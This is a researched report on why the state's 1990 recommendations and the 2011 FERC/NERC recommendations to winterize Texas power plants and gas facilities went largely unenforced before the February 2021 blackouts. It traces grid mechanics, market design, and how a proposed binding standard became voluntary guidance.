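# Why Warnings About Winterizing the Texas Power Grid Went Unheeded Before the February 2021 Blackouts

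## The Texas power grid, its market and its regulators

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri disabled so many power plants in Texas that the operator of the state's main grid cut off power to millions of people, some for as long as four days, to keep the grid from collapsing. It was the largest controlled blackout in US history. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the loss of power. The state's utility regulator had described the plants' vulnerability to cold after a freeze in December 1989, and federal investigators described it again after blackouts in February 2011.

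Those investigators came from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate trade in electricity and gas, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-based organization that drafts reliability rules for the grid. In their *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011), they attributed two thirds of the lost generation directly to the weather, above all to water that froze in exposed instruments and pipes. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) described a much larger failure, in which freezing was again the leading cause and a shortage of natural gas the second.

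The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit corporation, operates the Texas power grid, but other companies own the power plants and lines. ERCOT's territory covers about three quarters of the state's land and 90 percent of its electricity demand. At the time of the storm, natural gas plants made up 52 percent of the grid's generating capacity, wind 25 percent and coal 12 percent.

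### Balance, frequency and load shed

Storing electricity in large quantities is expensive, so plants have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Operators monitor that balance through the grid's frequency, the rate at which its alternating current cycles. In North America the target is 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). All the large conventional generators on a grid turn in step with this frequency, many of them at 3,600 revolutions per minute. When one plant drops out, demand stays the same, and for a few seconds the remaining generators supply the missing energy from their own momentum. This slows them down, and the frequency falls.

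When a plant fails, the grid's frequency falls faster if less heavy machinery is turning. FERC and NERC compare two plant failures of similar size in ERCOT. The 2009 failure removed 890 megawatts (MW) when demand was about 49,000 MW. The 2010 failure removed 837 MW when demand was about 24,000 MW and far fewer generators were running, and the frequency dropped more than twice as fast.

When the grid's frequency drops, governors on the running generators add power within seconds. Automatic signals from the control room then adjust selected plants, and after that the operators start more units or call on customers who have agreed to reduce their use. Each of these steps needs spare capacity. In 2011 ERCOT required at least 2,300 MW in reserve, and its largest single unit was 1,354 MW. Customers under contract supplied up to half of that reserve, and their equipment disconnected automatically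 if the frequency fell to 59.7 Hz. At 59.3 Hz, relays would automatically cut off about 5 percent of all demand.

Generators have relays that disconnect them when the grid's frequency stays too low, because running at the wrong speed can damage a turbine. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage, which can trigger more disconnections and eventually black out the entire grid. Operators would then have to restart it using "black start" units, the few plants able to start without outside power. During the 2011 freeze, nearly half of ERCOT's black start units were out for scheduled work or failed.

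When power plants can't meet demand, grid operators shed load, deliberately cutting power to some customers to bring demand down to what the plants still running can supply. ERCOT decides how many megawatts to cut, and the local transmission and distribution companies open the circuits, rotating the outages from one area to the next. Early on February 15, 2021, ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to raise the grid's frequency before about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected automatically, and they did so by shedding load.

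The companies can rotate outages among only some of their circuits, because they spare those that serve hospitals, police stations and similar users and must keep at least 25 percent of demand available for the automatic relays. As the ordered cut grows, fewer circuits are left to rotate, and blackouts meant to last under an hour in each neighbourhood last for days in the same ones.

FERC and NERC judged that without load shedding in 2011, ERCOT would "very likely" have suffered uncontrolled blackouts across its whole territory, but they acknowledged that only a detailed simulation could show how far the collapse would have spread.

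### A nearly separate grid

Two grids, the Eastern and Western Interconnections, serve most of the United States and Canada, and Texas has its own. Four links join ERCOT to its neighbours, two to the Eastern grid and two to Mexico. They carry only as much power as operators schedule and keep the frequencies on either side independent, so extra power does not flow in automatically when Texas runs short. Together they can import at most 1,220 MW, less than 2 percent of the demand ERCOT recorded on the evening of February 14, 2021.

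ERCOT's neighbours are much better connected to other grids. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), to the north, and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), to the east, are connected to each other by 193 lines, and MISO has another 263 to the rest of the Eastern grid. When the storm hit them, MISO and SPP together imported nearly 13,000 MW from further east, where the weather was milder. At their worst points they shed a combined 3,418 MW, while ERCOT shed 20,000 MW.

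More transmission lines to neighbouring grids would have helped ERCOT, but comparing it with its neighbours overstates how much, because ERCOT also lost far more generation than they did. SPP, short of power itself, reduced its exports to Texas on February 15 and 16. A link to a region hit by the same cold may deliver little power when it is needed. FERC and NERC recommended further study of additional connections but did not say that ERCOT should build them.

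Texas utilities joined their systems during the Second World War and, for political reasons, kept the combined grid inside the state afterwards. Federal authority over wholesale electricity is based on trade between states, so it does not cover power that never leaves Texas. In 1976 a utility holding company tried to bring the grid under federal authority by connecting it to Oklahoma for a few hours one night. Lawsuits followed, but the grid kept its exemption.

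### How cold stops a power plant

Ice can shut down a steam plant even when it forms in a pipe that carries no steam and powers no equipment. In many boilers, water and steam separate in a large vessel called the steam drum. The water level there has to stay within a narrow range, because the boiler tubes overheat if it is too low and water can reach the turbine if it is too high.

The controls calculate the water level in the drum from pressure, since deeper water presses harder on the bottom. One thin pipe, called a sensing line, runs from the bottom of the drum. A second runs from the top, because the steam above the water adds pressure that must be subtracted. A transmitter compares the two pressures and sends the result to the control room as an electrical signal.

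Both lines hold standing water, including the upper one, where steam condenses and collects. Standing water freezes more easily than flowing water, and some of these lines run a long way through the open air. Once ice plugs a line, the true pressure no longer reaches the transmitter, which then sends a false signal. To protect the boiler, the controls shut the unit down, or "trip" it, even though nothing is wrong with the boiler. In February 2011 a false high-water reading tripped JK Spruce Unit 2, a 785 MW coal unit. Frozen lines on steam drums alone took out 43 units in ERCOT during that freeze.

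Cold weather can also freeze moisture in the compressed air that works valves and controls, thicken lubricating oil, and coat wind turbine blades with ice. Some of these faults stop a unit, and others leave it running below its normal capacity, which the industry calls a derate.

The remedies, known together as winterization, are mostly simple. Heat tracing warms a pipe with an electric cable fixed along it. Insulation slows heat loss, and windbreaks help because moving air cools a pipe much faster than still air. Owners can also put enclosures and heaters around sensitive equipment, drain unneeded lines, and start a unit before the cold arrives so that its own heat protects it.

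Freeze protection equipment needs upkeep. In 2011 the Ingleside plant lost two units whose sensing lines had heat tracing, because the circuit breakers feeding the heating cable had tripped. At another unit, staff had unplugged the oil heaters in the summer of 2009 to prevent overheating, and nobody had plugged them back in. FERC and NERC also found that owners of existing plants often did not know precisely the ambient design temperature, the lowest outside temperature at which the unit could run.

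Texas power plants are by design more exposed to the weather than northern ones. In cold states, builders usually put boilers and turbines indoors, where heat from the machinery keeps the pipes warm. In the South, they commonly leave this equipment outdoors so that heat does not build up in summer. This makes sense for ERCOT on nearly every day of the year, because its demand peaks in summer.

### Freeze-offs at gas wells

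Gas wells are also vulnerable to cold. Gas comes out of the ground with some water, and the equipment on top of a well is typically uncovered and uninsulated. In a hard frost the water freezes and blocks the flow, which the industry calls a freeze-off. Icy roads can also stop production, because trucks have to haul away the water that collects in tanks beside the wells. If the trucks can't get through, the tanks fill and the well shuts down automatically. Producers can inject methanol as antifreeze, heat or bury the lines, and empty the tanks before a storm.

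Gas and electricity also depend on each other. Many wells, gathering lines and processing plants run on electric pumps and compressors, so blackouts imposed to protect the grid can also cut the fuel supply of power plants it needs. In 2011, blackouts and other power cuts to customers caused or contributed to more than a quarter of the lost gas production in two of the main Texas basins, the Permian and the Fort Worth. Power plants may then struggle to get the remaining gas, because many buy gas or pipeline space on contracts that the supplier may interrupt, and homes that need heating come first.

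### The energy-only market

ERCOT also runs the wholesale market in which plant owners sell their power. In a day-ahead market, owners offer electricity for each hour of the following day, and ERCOT chooses the cheapest set of plants that can safely meet the forecast demand. A real-time market then adjusts for differences between the forecast and actual conditions. As supply tightens, ERCOT accepts more expensive offers and the price rises, up to a cap.

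Several other US grid operators also run a capacity market, which pays plant owners for committing to be available. ERCOT has an energy-only market, in which generators earn money only by selling energy, apart from payments for short-term reserves and similar services. The few hours of very high prices are meant to replace capacity payments by rewarding whoever has a plant running when power is scarce, giving investors a reason to build and maintain spare plants. When the price hit the cap on February 2, 2011, the worst day of that freeze, FERC and NERC treated it as the expected result of the design, and ERCOT's independent market monitor found no manipulation.

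In principle the same prices reward winterization. An owner whose plant keeps running through a freeze sells power at peak prices, while an owner who has sold power a day ahead still has a financial obligation to meet if the plant trips. But the owner pays for heat tracing and its upkeep every year, and the income depends on a freeze that may not come for a decade. Owners receive no separate payment for being able to run at 10°F. In 2021, FERC and NERC recommended that owners have an opportunity to recover the cost of retrofitting their plants.

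### Who could order what before 2021

FERC and NERC had the strongest powers. Under a law that Congress passed in 2005, NERC drafts reliability standards, FERC approves them, and regional bodies check compliance. The Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE) does this in ERCOT's territory. The standards are binding on individual Texas power plants, even though FERC has no authority over ERCOT's market. One standard, in force since 2015, requires every generator in ERCOT to help steady the frequency after a disturbance, and each unit receives a score for its performance.

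In 2011 FERC and NERC found that no state, regional or federal standard directly required generators to winterize, which left the matter to "plant or corporate choices". One standard mentioned winterization as something to consider in emergency plans, but it applied to grid operators and transmission companies, not power plants. FERC did not approve a requirement for generators to have a cold-weather plan until August 2021, six months after the storm.

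The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) regulates electricity in the state and oversees ERCOT. Its recommendations after the 1989 freeze were not mandatory, and over the years plant owners stopped following them. A June 2011 state law required generators to report their emergency operations procedures and the PUCT to review them, but it did not require owners to protect specific equipment. FERC and NERC urged legislatures in the region to go further by mandating winterization plans and setting penalties for ignoring them.

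A different agency, the Railroad Commission of Texas, regulates oil and gas wells and the pipelines that stay within the state. Its rules cover matters such as well spacing, waste, safety and the plugging of old wells. FERC regulates interstate pipelines but not gas producers, and no government agency tracks daily gas production. After the 2021 storm, FERC and NERC had to ask Congress, state legislatures and regulators to require cold-weather plans from gas facilities.

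ERCOT knew more than the regulators about the state of the grid but had less authority over the condition of the plants. It could order a load shed and tell running units how much to produce. Under its 2011 rules, it had to accept an owner's request to take a unit out of service if the request came more than eight days ahead, unless the outage would break a reliability standard or ERCOT's own protocols. More than 11,000 MW was out under this rule when the 2011 freeze began. On February 8, 2021, a week before the blackouts, ERCOT warned plant operators to prepare for severe cold, but whether a plant had working heat tracing by then was up to its owner.

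## What the reports after the 1989 and 2011 freezes recommended

Two official reports examined the causes of Texas's winter blackouts before Winter Storm Uri. The PUCT's electric division issued the first in November 1990, after the December 1989 freeze. FERC and NERC issued a much longer one in August 2011, after that February's blackouts.

### The December 1989 freeze

On the morning of December 22, 1989, demand on the ERCOT grid reached a record 38,300 MW. The running plants could produce only 1,500 MW more, but the utilities got through the peak without cutting off ordinary customers. The temperature kept falling that night, to 7°F in Houston, -1°F in Dallas and -7°F in Abilene. By midnight the weather had disabled about 3,000 MW of generation, according to FERC and NERC, and another 4,700 MW failed before 7 a.m.

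The utilities disconnected customers who had agreed to interruptions, and at 7:49 a.m. ERCOT told the companies that were short of power to cut off others too. Houston Lighting and Power had already started, and raised its cut to 1,000 MW. The frequency returned to 60 Hz, but around 10:20 seven units producing 1,275 MW failed almost together and it dropped to 59.65 Hz. ERCOT ordered rolling blackouts across the whole system for the first time in its history, and the grid steadied within ten minutes. The utilities shed 1,710 MW in all, 4.5 percent of peak demand, over just under six hours.

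Gas ran short as well. Zarnikau, who directed the PUCT's electric division in 1989, compares this freeze with the 2021 storm in *Vulnerabilities in the Texas Electricity Market*. The supplier Lone Star Gas curtailed deliveries to utilities in North Texas early on December 21, and many utilities in South Texas lost their gas the next morning. Much of the gas fleet could also burn fuel oil at the time, so plants switched to oil and mostly kept running, though the switch reduced their output by about 1,500 MW. Ten months before the freeze, the PUCT's staff had published a forecast warning that severe cold might interrupt the gas supply and that some units would produce less on oil.

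The two storms were about equally cold. Austin had the same low temperature in both, Dallas was one degree colder in 2021, and Houston was six degrees colder in 1989. Yet Zarnikau calls the 1989 event "an inconvenience" and the 2021 event "a disaster", and reports no deaths linked to the 1989 outages. Besides the oil-burning plants, ERCOT had more spare capacity in 1989, when its capacity exceeded expected summer demand by more than 20 percent.

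### The PUCT's report of November 1990

The PUCT's report, *Electric Utility Response to the Winter Freeze*, traced the plant failures mainly to neglected equipment, namely poorly insulated instrument sensing lines and heat tracing that did not work or was too weak. The commission advised utilities to improve their winterization and wrote that, even in Texas, plant operators "must prepare for cold weather emergencies" and keep attending to the problem.

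Utilities chose their own remedies. *February power blackouts across Texas echoed 1989 failures, state report* (Swickard, 2011) reproduces an Austin American-Statesman account in which some companies told the commission that they had rethought their whole approach to cold weather, while others had only added insulation to the equipment that froze. According to the report, "only direct experience with another deep freeze" would show whether the fixes were sufficient.

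The next deep freeze to cause blackouts came 21 years later. By then the PUCT had only one copy of the report left, "apparently unread and unheeded" in its library, according to *An unusual weather event and rolling blackouts* (2011), a Texas Vox post by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen Texas. The group was campaigning for stricter regulation, and the single copy at the commission does not show how many the utilities had kept. But the group was right that the state had set up no way to make sure anyone followed the report's suggestions.

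### The February 2011 blackouts

FERC opened an inquiry on February 14, 2011, twelve days after the worst of the blackouts. It asked its staff to find the causes and identify ways to prevent a recurrence, and put off deciding whether to investigate rule violations. NERC was already analyzing the event, and in May the two staffs formed a joint task force.

The task force sent 122 data requests to grid operators and electricity companies and 92 to gas companies, and received about 54 gigabytes of data. Its members visited 15 generators in ERCOT, where they inspected the failed equipment and the freeze protection and interviewed staff and executives. For the gas side, they relied on meetings, telephone conferences and a survey of 15 larger producers that accounted for almost 40 percent of output in the five gas basins serving the region. Before publishing, they privately asked industry associations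 whether the preliminary recommendations were practical, and incorporated some of their comments.

The report on the 2011 freeze found that 210 generating units in ERCOT tripped, ran below capacity or failed to start between February 1 and 4. In the first two days, 193 units lost a total of 29,729 MW. This total includes units that had come back by the time others failed. The net loss peaked at 14,702 MW on the morning of February 2. Counting units that were out for scheduled work, about a third of the fleet was unavailable at the lowest point. ERCOT ordered power cuts totaling 4,000 MW, which affected 3.2 million customers.

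ERCOT's own early figures were lower. In *ERCOT Statement on 2/2 Grid Emergency Event*, Dumas told a US Senate committee that about 82 generating units and more than 8,000 MW had been lost. These figures included only units that tripped or failed to start on February 2.

ERCOT had not expected a shortage. It had 3,100 MW of reserves on February 1, above the required 2,300 MW, and had reported enough capacity to exceed the forecast winter peak by 57 percent. But FERC and NERC pointed out that this margin did not account for whether the plants could run in severe cold. Generators had received accurate forecasts of the storm.

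Across the Southwest, the task force attributed 67 percent of the lost generation, measured in megawatt-hours, directly to the weather and at least another 12 percent indirectly, through gas curtailments and trouble switching to other fuels. *Outages and Curtailments Southwest Cold Weather Event February 1-5*, which FERC staff members Hull and Pinkston (2011) presented to the commissioners in September, also gave the shares by number of units, 52 and 15 percent. The direct share is higher in megawatt-hours because the units that froze were larger than the others or stayed out longer.

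Demand on February 10 set a new winter record, and ERCOT did not have to shed load. FERC and NERC mostly credited the milder weather, but also the repairs and protective measures that plants still had in place from February 2.

### The same equipment, 21 years apart

The table compares the PUCT's description of the 1989 faults with the findings for 2011. The unit and megawatt counts for both freezes come from FERC and NERC.

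| | December 21–23, 1989 | February 1–2, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat tracing | Inoperative or inadequate | Failed or inadequate |
| Insulation | Inadequate on sensing lines | Inadequate |
| Frozen instruments | 34 units, 11,623 MW | 61 units, 13,924 MW |
| Other cold-weather faults | 9 units, 1,051 MW | 54 units, 6,365 MW |
| Fish blocking water intakes | 6 units, 1,385 MW | None reported |
| Gas curtailment | 1,500 MW | 15 units, 1,534 MW |
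| Faults unrelated to weather | 7 units, 1,246 MW | 63 units, 7,905 MW |

Frozen instruments accounted for 47 percent of the losses in 2011, down from 69 percent in 1989, but they were still the largest single problem. Of the units that failed in 1989, 43 were still in service in 2011, and 26 of those had problems again. That count includes every kind of problem, so it does not prove that the same pipe froze twice at any plant. But it fits the task force's finding that most of the trouble in 2011 came from the types of equipment that had failed in 1989, in many cases at the same generators.

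On the question the PUCT had left open in 1990, the task force concluded that the fixes had been inadequate or that owners had not maintained them. It wrote that because the advice was voluntary, efforts to follow it "lapsed with the passage of time". The task force also suggested that new owners or new staff might not have known the history. This is plausible, because in 1989 large utilities ran the plants along with the lines and the retail business, but by 2011 competing companies owned much of the generation.

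### What the 2011 report asked of plant owners and ERCOT

The advice to plant owners was detailed enough to use as a maintenance checklist. Before each winter, owners should inspect the breakers and fuses feeding every heat tracing circuit, look for broken wires and corrosion, and measure current and voltage to check that the cables produce as much heat as designed. They should check insulation for cuts and holes, and check it again after any repair nearby. They should keep standing water in pipes at 40°F or warmer whenever the temperature, including wind chill, is below freezing. They should also have thermometers in equipment enclosures and enough electrical circuits for portable heaters.

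Many of these recommendations addressed faults the task force had seen on its visits. An owner who checked the breakers before the cold arrived might have found a tripped circuit like the ones at the Ingleside plant. The task force also blamed management for a lack of accountability and of review by senior executives. It asked executives to set a winter policy each fall, assign responsibility, audit the work and repair known defects before the next winter.

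FERC and NERC recommended designing new plants for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city, accounting for wind. They recommended that owners of existing plants commission an engineering analysis of how cold it could get before each unit failed. Neither recommendation required owners to make old plants able to run at a particular temperature, so an owner who learned that a unit would fail at 15°F could follow the advice on existing plants without upgrading it.

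Several recommendations would have given ERCOT more information and authority. The task force said ERCOT should collect and verify every unit's temperature limits and compare them with the forecast before deciding which plants to count on. In extreme cold, ERCOT should be able to raise the reserve requirement well above 2,300 MW, order units to start early, and cancel maintenance outages it had already approved. The task force recognized that warming up a plant on ERCOT's orders costs the owner money, but did not say who should pay.

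The task force also asked planners to test whether the grid would survive a repeat of the 2011 freeze, as "a possible extreme scenario". This was a weak test because the 1989 freeze had been colder. The task force's report put the Dallas-area low at 13°F in 2011 and -1°F in 1989. In 2021 Zarnikau criticized ERCOT's staff for still using 2011 as their severe winter case, calling it relatively mild compared with 1989.

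One of the key findings of FERC and NERC was "the lack of any state, regional or Reliability Standards that directly require generators" to winterize. In the headline of Recommendation 11, they asked the southwestern states to "examine whether" they should require generators to submit winterization plans, and to consider legislation. The explanation beneath it was firmer, saying that state laws should ideally make the plans mandatory and that legislatures should consider penalties and a requirement that senior managers vouch for the plans. NERC's staff added that it would propose changing the federal reliability standards to require plant owners to develop, maintain and carry out such plans. Hull and Pinkston told the commissioners that, with prompt action, a standard could be in place before the winter of 2012, but the effort ended in a voluntary guideline.

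Texas had acted on part of this with a June 2011 law, which FERC and NERC called a starting point. KVUE reported that the law's author, former state senator Glenn Hegar, said during the 2021 blackouts that it clearly had not gone far enough.

### The cost of the fixes

FERC and NERC acknowledged that every preventive measure costs money and that the question of how much to spend was "not an easy one to answer". But they judged that in many cases the fixes "would not be unduly expensive" and that their recommendations were economically reasonable. They based this partly on the improvements many utilities had already begun after the February 2011 freeze. The recommendations on heat tracing, insulation and windbreaks did not include prices, so an owner could not compare a measure's cost with the sales it might save.

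In discussing the benefits of winterizing, the task force wrote that severe cold came to the Southwest every few years, and listed freezes in 1983, 1989, 2003, 2006, 2008 and 2010. Of those six, only the 1989 freeze had led to rolling blackouts in ERCOT. The task force described the probability of a winter emergency as apparently low, but argued that owners should prepare for winter as seriously as for summer because cutting power in winter "places lives and property at risk".

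### The recommendations on gas

Gas wells and processing plants had also performed poorly. Gas flow from the producing basins in Texas and New Mexico fell by about 20 percent, and more than 50,000 customers in New Mexico, Arizona and Texas lost gas service. Some went without gas for as long as a week because crews had to visit each home to shut off the meter and relight the pilot lights.

The gas recommendations went to state lawmakers, regulators and the industry, because FERC had no authority over the companies involved. As Hull and Pinkston summarized them, Texas and New Mexico should determine whether minimum winterization standards for gas production and processing "could be adopted". State utility commissions should check that gas companies had workable plans for cutting off customers in an emergency. Regulators and companies should also decide when homes should get gas before power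 plants. The task force said more gas storage near the cities might have prevented most of the gas outages.

These recommendations were much vaguer than the ones for power plants, and included no temperature to design for and no list of equipment to inspect. Part of the reason was doubt about what winterization could achieve. Producers told the task force that even better-protected wells would shut down in a bad freeze because icy roads would keep water trucks from reaching them.

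### How good the warning was

The findings were public. FERC published the report, and its staff presented it to the commissioners in open session. The trade press also covered it. Power Magazine, for example, reported in the headline of *FERC, NERC* that the February blackouts could have been avoided.

The warning about power plant equipment was also accurate, since freezing was again the leading cause of failure in 2021. There is some evidence that the remedies worked where owners applied them. During the 2021 storm, reporters contacted owners whose plants had failed in 2011. Bryan Texas Utilities, which had lost a coal plant for a few hours in 2011, said it had since weatherized its units and none of its four plants failed in 2021, according to KVUE. Garland Power & Light, which had lost three plants in 2011, also reported no failures. Most owners did not answer, and those with a good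 record had more reason to reply, so these two cases are weak evidence about the other plants.

FERC and NERC's judgement about gas was less sound. They concluded that gas shortages were "not a significant cause" of the generator outages in the 2011 freeze, which was true of that week. Inadequate fuel supply took out 1,282 MW in ERCOT over five days, less than a tenth of the net capacity missing at the worst moment. But the 1989 freeze was more severe, and gas shortages had caused few losses then only because so many plants could burn oil. By 2011, 16 percent of ERCOT's capacity was listed as able to switch fuels, and a quarter of the 20 units that tried to switch during the freeze failed.

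The report also described power plants running short of gas. In February 2003, during a lesser cold spell, a gas curtailment tripped three units and removed 745 MW, and ERCOT declared an emergency. On the morning of February 2, 2011, during rolling blackouts, the Railroad Commission asked the pipeline company Atmos to send more gas to the Lake Hubbard power station near Dallas. Atmos said it could not without cutting off homes and businesses that had firm contracts. The power station's contract let Atmos interrupt its supply, so the station did not get the gas.

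The task force recognized that power plants increasingly relied on gas, and gas compressors on electricity. It declined to make specific recommendations on this mutual dependence because it thought any solution should draw on more than one storm in one part of the country. It did find, however, that grid companies generally did not list gas facilities among the critical users to spare in a load shed. In Recommendation 25, it asked those companies to review the gas facilities on their lines, but left them to decide how much protection each should get.

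## How a proposed binding standard became voluntary guidance

In their August 2011 report on that year's blackouts, NERC's staff committed to proposing a federal rule on winterization. The proposal reached NERC's Standards Committee a year later and had been dropped by the summer of 2013. During the same period, Texas regulators considered a state rule and weakened it before adopting it.

### How NERC makes a standard

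A new reliability standard begins with a form called a Standard Authorization Request, in which a company, a grid operator or NERC's staff describes a problem and the kind of rule that might fix it. The Standards Committee decides whether to post the request for comment. A drafting team, usually engineers and compliance staff from power companies, then answers the comments and revises the request. If the project continues, the team writes the standard, collects more comments and puts the draft to an industry vote. A draft that fails goes back to the team. Once a draft passes, NERC's board sends it to FERC for approval.

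NERC sorts voters into ten segments and weights the votes by segment, so that a group with many voters cannot dominate the others. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2020) lists the segments, which include generators, transmission owners, customers and government bodies. But a large utility can belong to several segments at once. NERC's *Comment Report* (2019) shows that Duke Energy commented on a cold weather proposal as a member of four.

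This process draws on people who know the equipment. It also gives plant owners a say at every step before FERC sees a draft, while households have no compliance staff to do the same. Jackson, a reliability specialist at the plant services firm NAES, wrote that the exchange between drafters and voters "can go on for years" and advised generators that commenting and voting was "the only sure way to influence the standards" they would have to follow.

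The 2012 request for a standard had only a staff recommendation behind it. Even when FERC orders NERC to produce a standard, the industry votes on it first. In February 2023, FERC told NERC to strengthen a cold weather standard (Utility Dive, 2023). More than 56 percent of the segment-weighted vote went against the first draft, according to RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard*. When two drafts of a later version also failed, NERC's board used a special authority to proceed without the industry's approval (T&D World, *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3*, 2025).

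### The request of 2012 and 2013

On September 13, 2012, the Standards Committee accepted the winterization request for posting and formed a team to answer the comments and recommend whether to proceed. NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) lists the five members, all of whom worked for companies that owned power plants. The chair came from American Electric Power (AEP), and the others came from Southern Company, Minnesota Power, Salt River Project and PSEG Power Fossil.

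The team worked actively on the request, meeting repeatedly in person and by telephone. On March 20, 2013, it held a webinar that drew more than 200 people. It was rewriting the request to close a gap in EOP-001, the emergency planning standard, which left out power plants. The new version was ready to go out for comment in early April.

NERC's Operating Committee had approved a voluntary guideline, *Generating Unit Winter Weather Readiness*, on March 5, two weeks before the webinar. On April 2, NERC's staff told the drafting team that the Operating Committee and the Reliability Issues Steering Committee had recommended stopping the request and using the guideline as the basis for dealing with the problem. The team then gave way. It recommended that the Standards Committee reject the request at its meeting on June 5 and 6, and acknowledged that "the prevailing opinion of the industry" was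 against continuing.

The team recommended rejecting the request, although in its explanation it wrote of suspending the request so that owners could apply the guideline. It expected NERC to review the guideline every year, update it when necessary and publicize it through announcements and webinars. It did not name any result, such as another round of frozen plants, that would revive the proposal for a binding standard.

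### The stated root cause

According to the drafting team, the two committees believed that the root cause of the 2011 event was "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices". If they were right, a guideline was a sensible remedy because it is a way to share good practice.

Part of the record supports them, since many owners had not known their plants' temperature limits and some had taken over plants since 1989.

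Many of the 2011 failures, however, happened where people already knew how to protect equipment from the cold. Some plant owners had installed heat tracing or heaters and then failed to keep them working. FERC and NERC had pointed out that voluntary efforts had lapsed and that there was no binding standard, but the committees mentioned neither in their account of the root cause.

The guideline improved on 1990, when the PUCT gave its advice once and did not follow up. Yearly webinars could remind owners what to do, but NERC could not learn from them whether a particular owner had checked its breakers.

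### Senate Bill 1133 and the plans on file

The Texas Legislature acted sooner than NERC but required less. On May 23, 2011, three months before FERC and NERC published their findings, it passed Senate Bill 1133, which required the PUCT to review generators' emergency operations plans. The commission also had to judge whether the grid could withstand extreme weather "in the upcoming year", consider the forecast for that year, and recommend improvements to the plans. A one-year view suits drought, which builds slowly, but a severe freeze is unlikely in any given year, and a forecast made months ahead would probably miss it.

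Generators were already filing plans before the blackouts under section 25.53 of the PUCT's substantive rules, adopted in December 2007. Each generating company had to file either its full plan or a "comprehensive summary" that covered its weatherization procedures, alternative fuels and priorities for restoring generation. Each company also needed a hurricane plan, a pandemic plan, a yearly drill and a sworn statement that the relevant staff knew the plan and would follow it. The rule did not specify what weather a plant should be ready for. City-owned utilities did not have to file, though some did voluntarily.

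The PUCT hired the engineering consultancy Quanta Technology to carry out the review. For its *Report on Extreme Weather Preparedness Best Practices* (2012), the firm first read 130 summaries on file at the commission, many of which had too little detail to show whether a plant had specific weatherization plans. It then checked 119 full plans, which the PUCT had asked companies to send to ERCOT, against eleven criteria. The criteria included whether a plan stated the plant's weather limits, identified the points where the plant could fail, and gave staff checklists.

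Many plans dealt with fires, chemical spills and bomb threats but not with extreme weather. Those that covered storms focused more on protecting people and equipment than on keeping the plant running. Plants other than wind farms generally gave no temperature limits. About 47 percent of the full plans contained some kind of cold weather checklist.

That figure understates how many owners had prepared. Wind turbines shut down automatically outside a set temperature range, so their owners had little to put on a checklist, and other companies often kept winter procedures in separate documents. A Texas RE survey also indicated that generators had done considerable work since the blackouts, but the PUCT could not have learned from its own files which generators had done it. Quanta Technology noted that the commission also had no authority to punish a generator for failing to carry out its emergency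 operations plan, only for violating PUCT rules or ERCOT protocols.

The firm concluded that ERCOT had ample capacity to withstand extreme weather in the coming winter. In its worst winter case, demand was 18 percent above forecast, and breakdowns and drought removed 9,818 MW on top of scheduled maintenance. That still left 3,244 MW in reserve, above the 2,300 MW at which ERCOT would declare an emergency. But the Legislature had ordered the study because of the February 2011 blackouts, which were caused by plant failures whose net loss peaked at 14,702 MW. Replacing the 9,818 MW with that loss turns the surplus into a shortage of about 1,640 MW.

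### Quanta's advice

Quanta Technology judged that the measures northern plants relied on were "not overly burdensome or complex". It rated them on a ten-point scale of relative cost and risk, and found that identifying critical equipment, checking its temperature limits and training staff each season were the best value. Keeping idle units warm and ready also reduced the risk substantially but cost much more. The firm warned that permanent enclosures and similar changes could make a plant perform worse in the Texas summer, and suggested weighing them against temporary protection.

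The firm thought the harder task was getting owners to keep up the work, because vigilance "tends to diminish as time passes". It pointed out that companies paid attention to NERC's standards partly because a violation could cost a million dollars a day. It saw no logic in having standards against avoidable outages from cyberattacks or unmaintained equipment but not from cold. It urged the PUCT to consider writing its expectations for emergency plans into rules, and to require proof that owners had made their seasonal preparations.

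Yet when it recommended standard contents for the plans, Quanta Technology told the PUCT to balance any more specific requirements against "the powerful market incentives that already exist". These incentives were the high prices during a shortage, which the market capped at $3,000 per megawatt-hour during the 2011 freeze and at $4,500 by August 2012. But plants froze in February 2011 even though these incentives were in place and the price reached the cap.

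The firm also advised the PUCT to keep monitoring NERC's work on a continent-wide winterization standard. NERC had accepted the request for this standard two weeks before the firm finished its report, and nine months later the drafting team recommended rejecting it.

### How the PUCT narrowed its rule

When the commissioners sent the study to the Legislature, they wrote that they expected to use it to amend the filing rule. They proposed changes in May 2014, according to *Power companies get exactly what they want*, an investigation The Texas Tribune published with ProPublica shortly after the 2021 storm. By then another cold spell, in January 2014, had helped disable nearly 50 generating units and brought ERCOT close to ordering blackouts. Luminant, the state's largest electricity producer, had more than a dozen generator failures in 12 hours. State regulators had already fined it $750,000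 for failing to deliver promised power in 2011.

The PUCT's proposal would have required generating companies to find and address every potential failure point in their plants, including any effects of "weather design limits". Luminant told the commission that this was unnecessary because every weather event was different, so an engineering analysis that tried to set a specific limit would be "rendered meaningless". The PUCT then softened the proposal, and the final rule required companies to address only the failure points they already knew about.

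Luminant had a technical point, because a single temperature can't describe a plant's limit exactly. Whether a pipe freezes also depends on the wind, how long the cold lasts and whether the unit is running. But FERC and NERC had recommended this kind of engineering analysis in 2011, and ERCOT would still have learned more from an approximate limit than from none. Michael Webber, a mechanical engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the original proposal could have helped locate weak spots, because one badly rated part in a thousand can bring a plant down. The narrower rule required few fixes from an owner that had never searched for weak spots.

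### Bills in the Legislature

Lawmakers had several chances to tighten oversight after 2011. The Texas Tribune describes these proposals:

| Year | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Require the PUCT to ensure that ERCOT kept adequate reserve power | Did not pass |
| 2011 | Enlarge ERCOT's board, with more seats for consumers | Did not pass |
| 2013 | Replace the governor's appointees on the PUCT with an elected commissioner | Did not pass |
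| 2013 | Raise the maximum penalty for breaking electricity rules from $25,000 to $100,000 a day | Left out of a broader reform bill; an amendment to restore it failed |
| 2015 | Make state agencies, including the PUCT, plan and budget for severe weather using the state climatologist's data | Did not pass |
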